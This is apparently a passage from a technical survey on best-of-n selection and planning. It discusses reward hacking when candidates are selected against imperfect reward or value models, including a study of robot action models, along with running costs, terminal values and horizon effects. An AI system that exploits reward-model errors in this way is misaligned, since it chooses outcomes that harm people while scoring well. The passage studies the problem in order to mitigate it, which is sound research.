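The same paper proposes InferenceTimePessimism, which accepts or rejects candidates at random in a way that keeps the result close to the base model. Its measure of closeness penalises large probability ratios more than KL divergence does. The method's guarantee does not get worse as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains.

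*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall on GSM8K but argues that this kind of rule is too conservative, since it also rejects better answers that are slightly unusual. Its alternative lowers a candidate's score when the reward model is uncertain about that candidate. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes another compromise, Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and adjusts how cautiously it selects. This follows the theory of Kwa and colleagues, but the planner can measure only the tail of the scores, and heavy-tailed scores can come from heavy-tailed true values rather than from errors.

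Of these experiments, the closest to planning is in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The system draws several candidate actions, predicts their results with a faulty model of the robot's dynamics, and scores them for safety and success. As the number of candidates grew, it more often chose actions whose predicted results were too optimistic. Moderately soft selection brought what the paper calls a modest improvement under both kinds of dynamics error tested, but no single setting was best for both safety and success under every error.

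### What end-point scores leave out

A score can measure a rollout's final state exactly and still miss harm done earlier in the rollout. Many planners score only the final state, for example by comparing a predicted final image with an image of the goal. A robot's final position doesn't record the steps that led to it, so this kind of score can miss harm done along the way. Scoring only the final state can be harmless for a language model. Kwa and colleagues describe text generation as a process whose reward depends only on the final state, but that state is the complete text, which includes every earlier step.

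A score that measures only the robot's final position ignores harm done along the way. Suppose a delivery robot starts 12 metres from a door, and its score is minus its distance from the door in metres after ten steps. One route crosses a flower bed and reaches the door, scoring 0. The other follows the path and ends 2 metres short, scoring −2. The robot takes the first route and tramples the flowers, and more rollouts would not change its choice.

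The planner usually corrects for this by subtracting a penalty at every step, called a running cost. With a penalty of 5 for each of three steps in the flower bed, that route scores −15 and the robot takes the path. With a penalty of 0.5, it scores −1.5 and the robot still crosses the bed. A high penalty can also stop useful work. If the path were closed, crossing the flower bed would score −15 and standing still would score −12, so the robot would stand still and never deliver the parcel.

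Running costs also cover only the harms that somebody listed. If hitting flowers has a cost but hitting a sleeping cat does not, selection favours a route through the cat if that route is shorter. The simulator must also check for harm often enough, because a fast vehicle can pass through a pedestrian between two simulated steps without registering a collision.

A rollout's score leaves out any harm that happens after the planning horizon. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and plans two seconds ahead, so its rollouts cover 60 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 64 metres to stop. If the score rewards distance covered, every rollout scores well until a wall comes within 60 metres. Even if the car replans continuously and brakes at once, it hits the wall at about 8 metres per second. This is the horizon effect known from computer chess, but it happens here because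 the horizon is shorter than the stopping distance, not because the planner chooses delaying moves that push the loss past the horizon.

The repair is a terminal value function, an estimate of everything that happens after the rollout ends. The full score of a rollout through states $s_1, \dots, s_H$ is then

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t) + \hat V(s_H),$$

where c is the running cost and $\hat V$ the terminal value. If $\hat V$ is very low for any state in which the car can no longer stop before the wall, a two-second horizon is enough to make it slow down in time.

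However, the terminal value is usually a learned estimate, and selecting the highest score favours its errors as it does any others. Suppose fifteen plans lead to fifteen equally good states, and the network's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 1.74 too high on average. Running each plan again does not help if it ends in the same state, because the network returns the same estimate. KataGo's network made this kind of error when it gave a losing position a win probability above 99%.

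Discounting can also hide late harm even when the network is accurate. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a loss of 1,000 that arrives 50 steps later lowers the value by only about 5.

A longer horizon makes the planner less dependent on $\hat V$. At three seconds the car's rollouts cover 90 metres, so the planner can detect the wall in time without any terminal value. But prediction errors accumulate over a longer rollout, and longer plans are harder to search. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the dynamics model or the value function is more reliable in the states the planner is likely to select. Average accuracy on past data is not enough to determine this.
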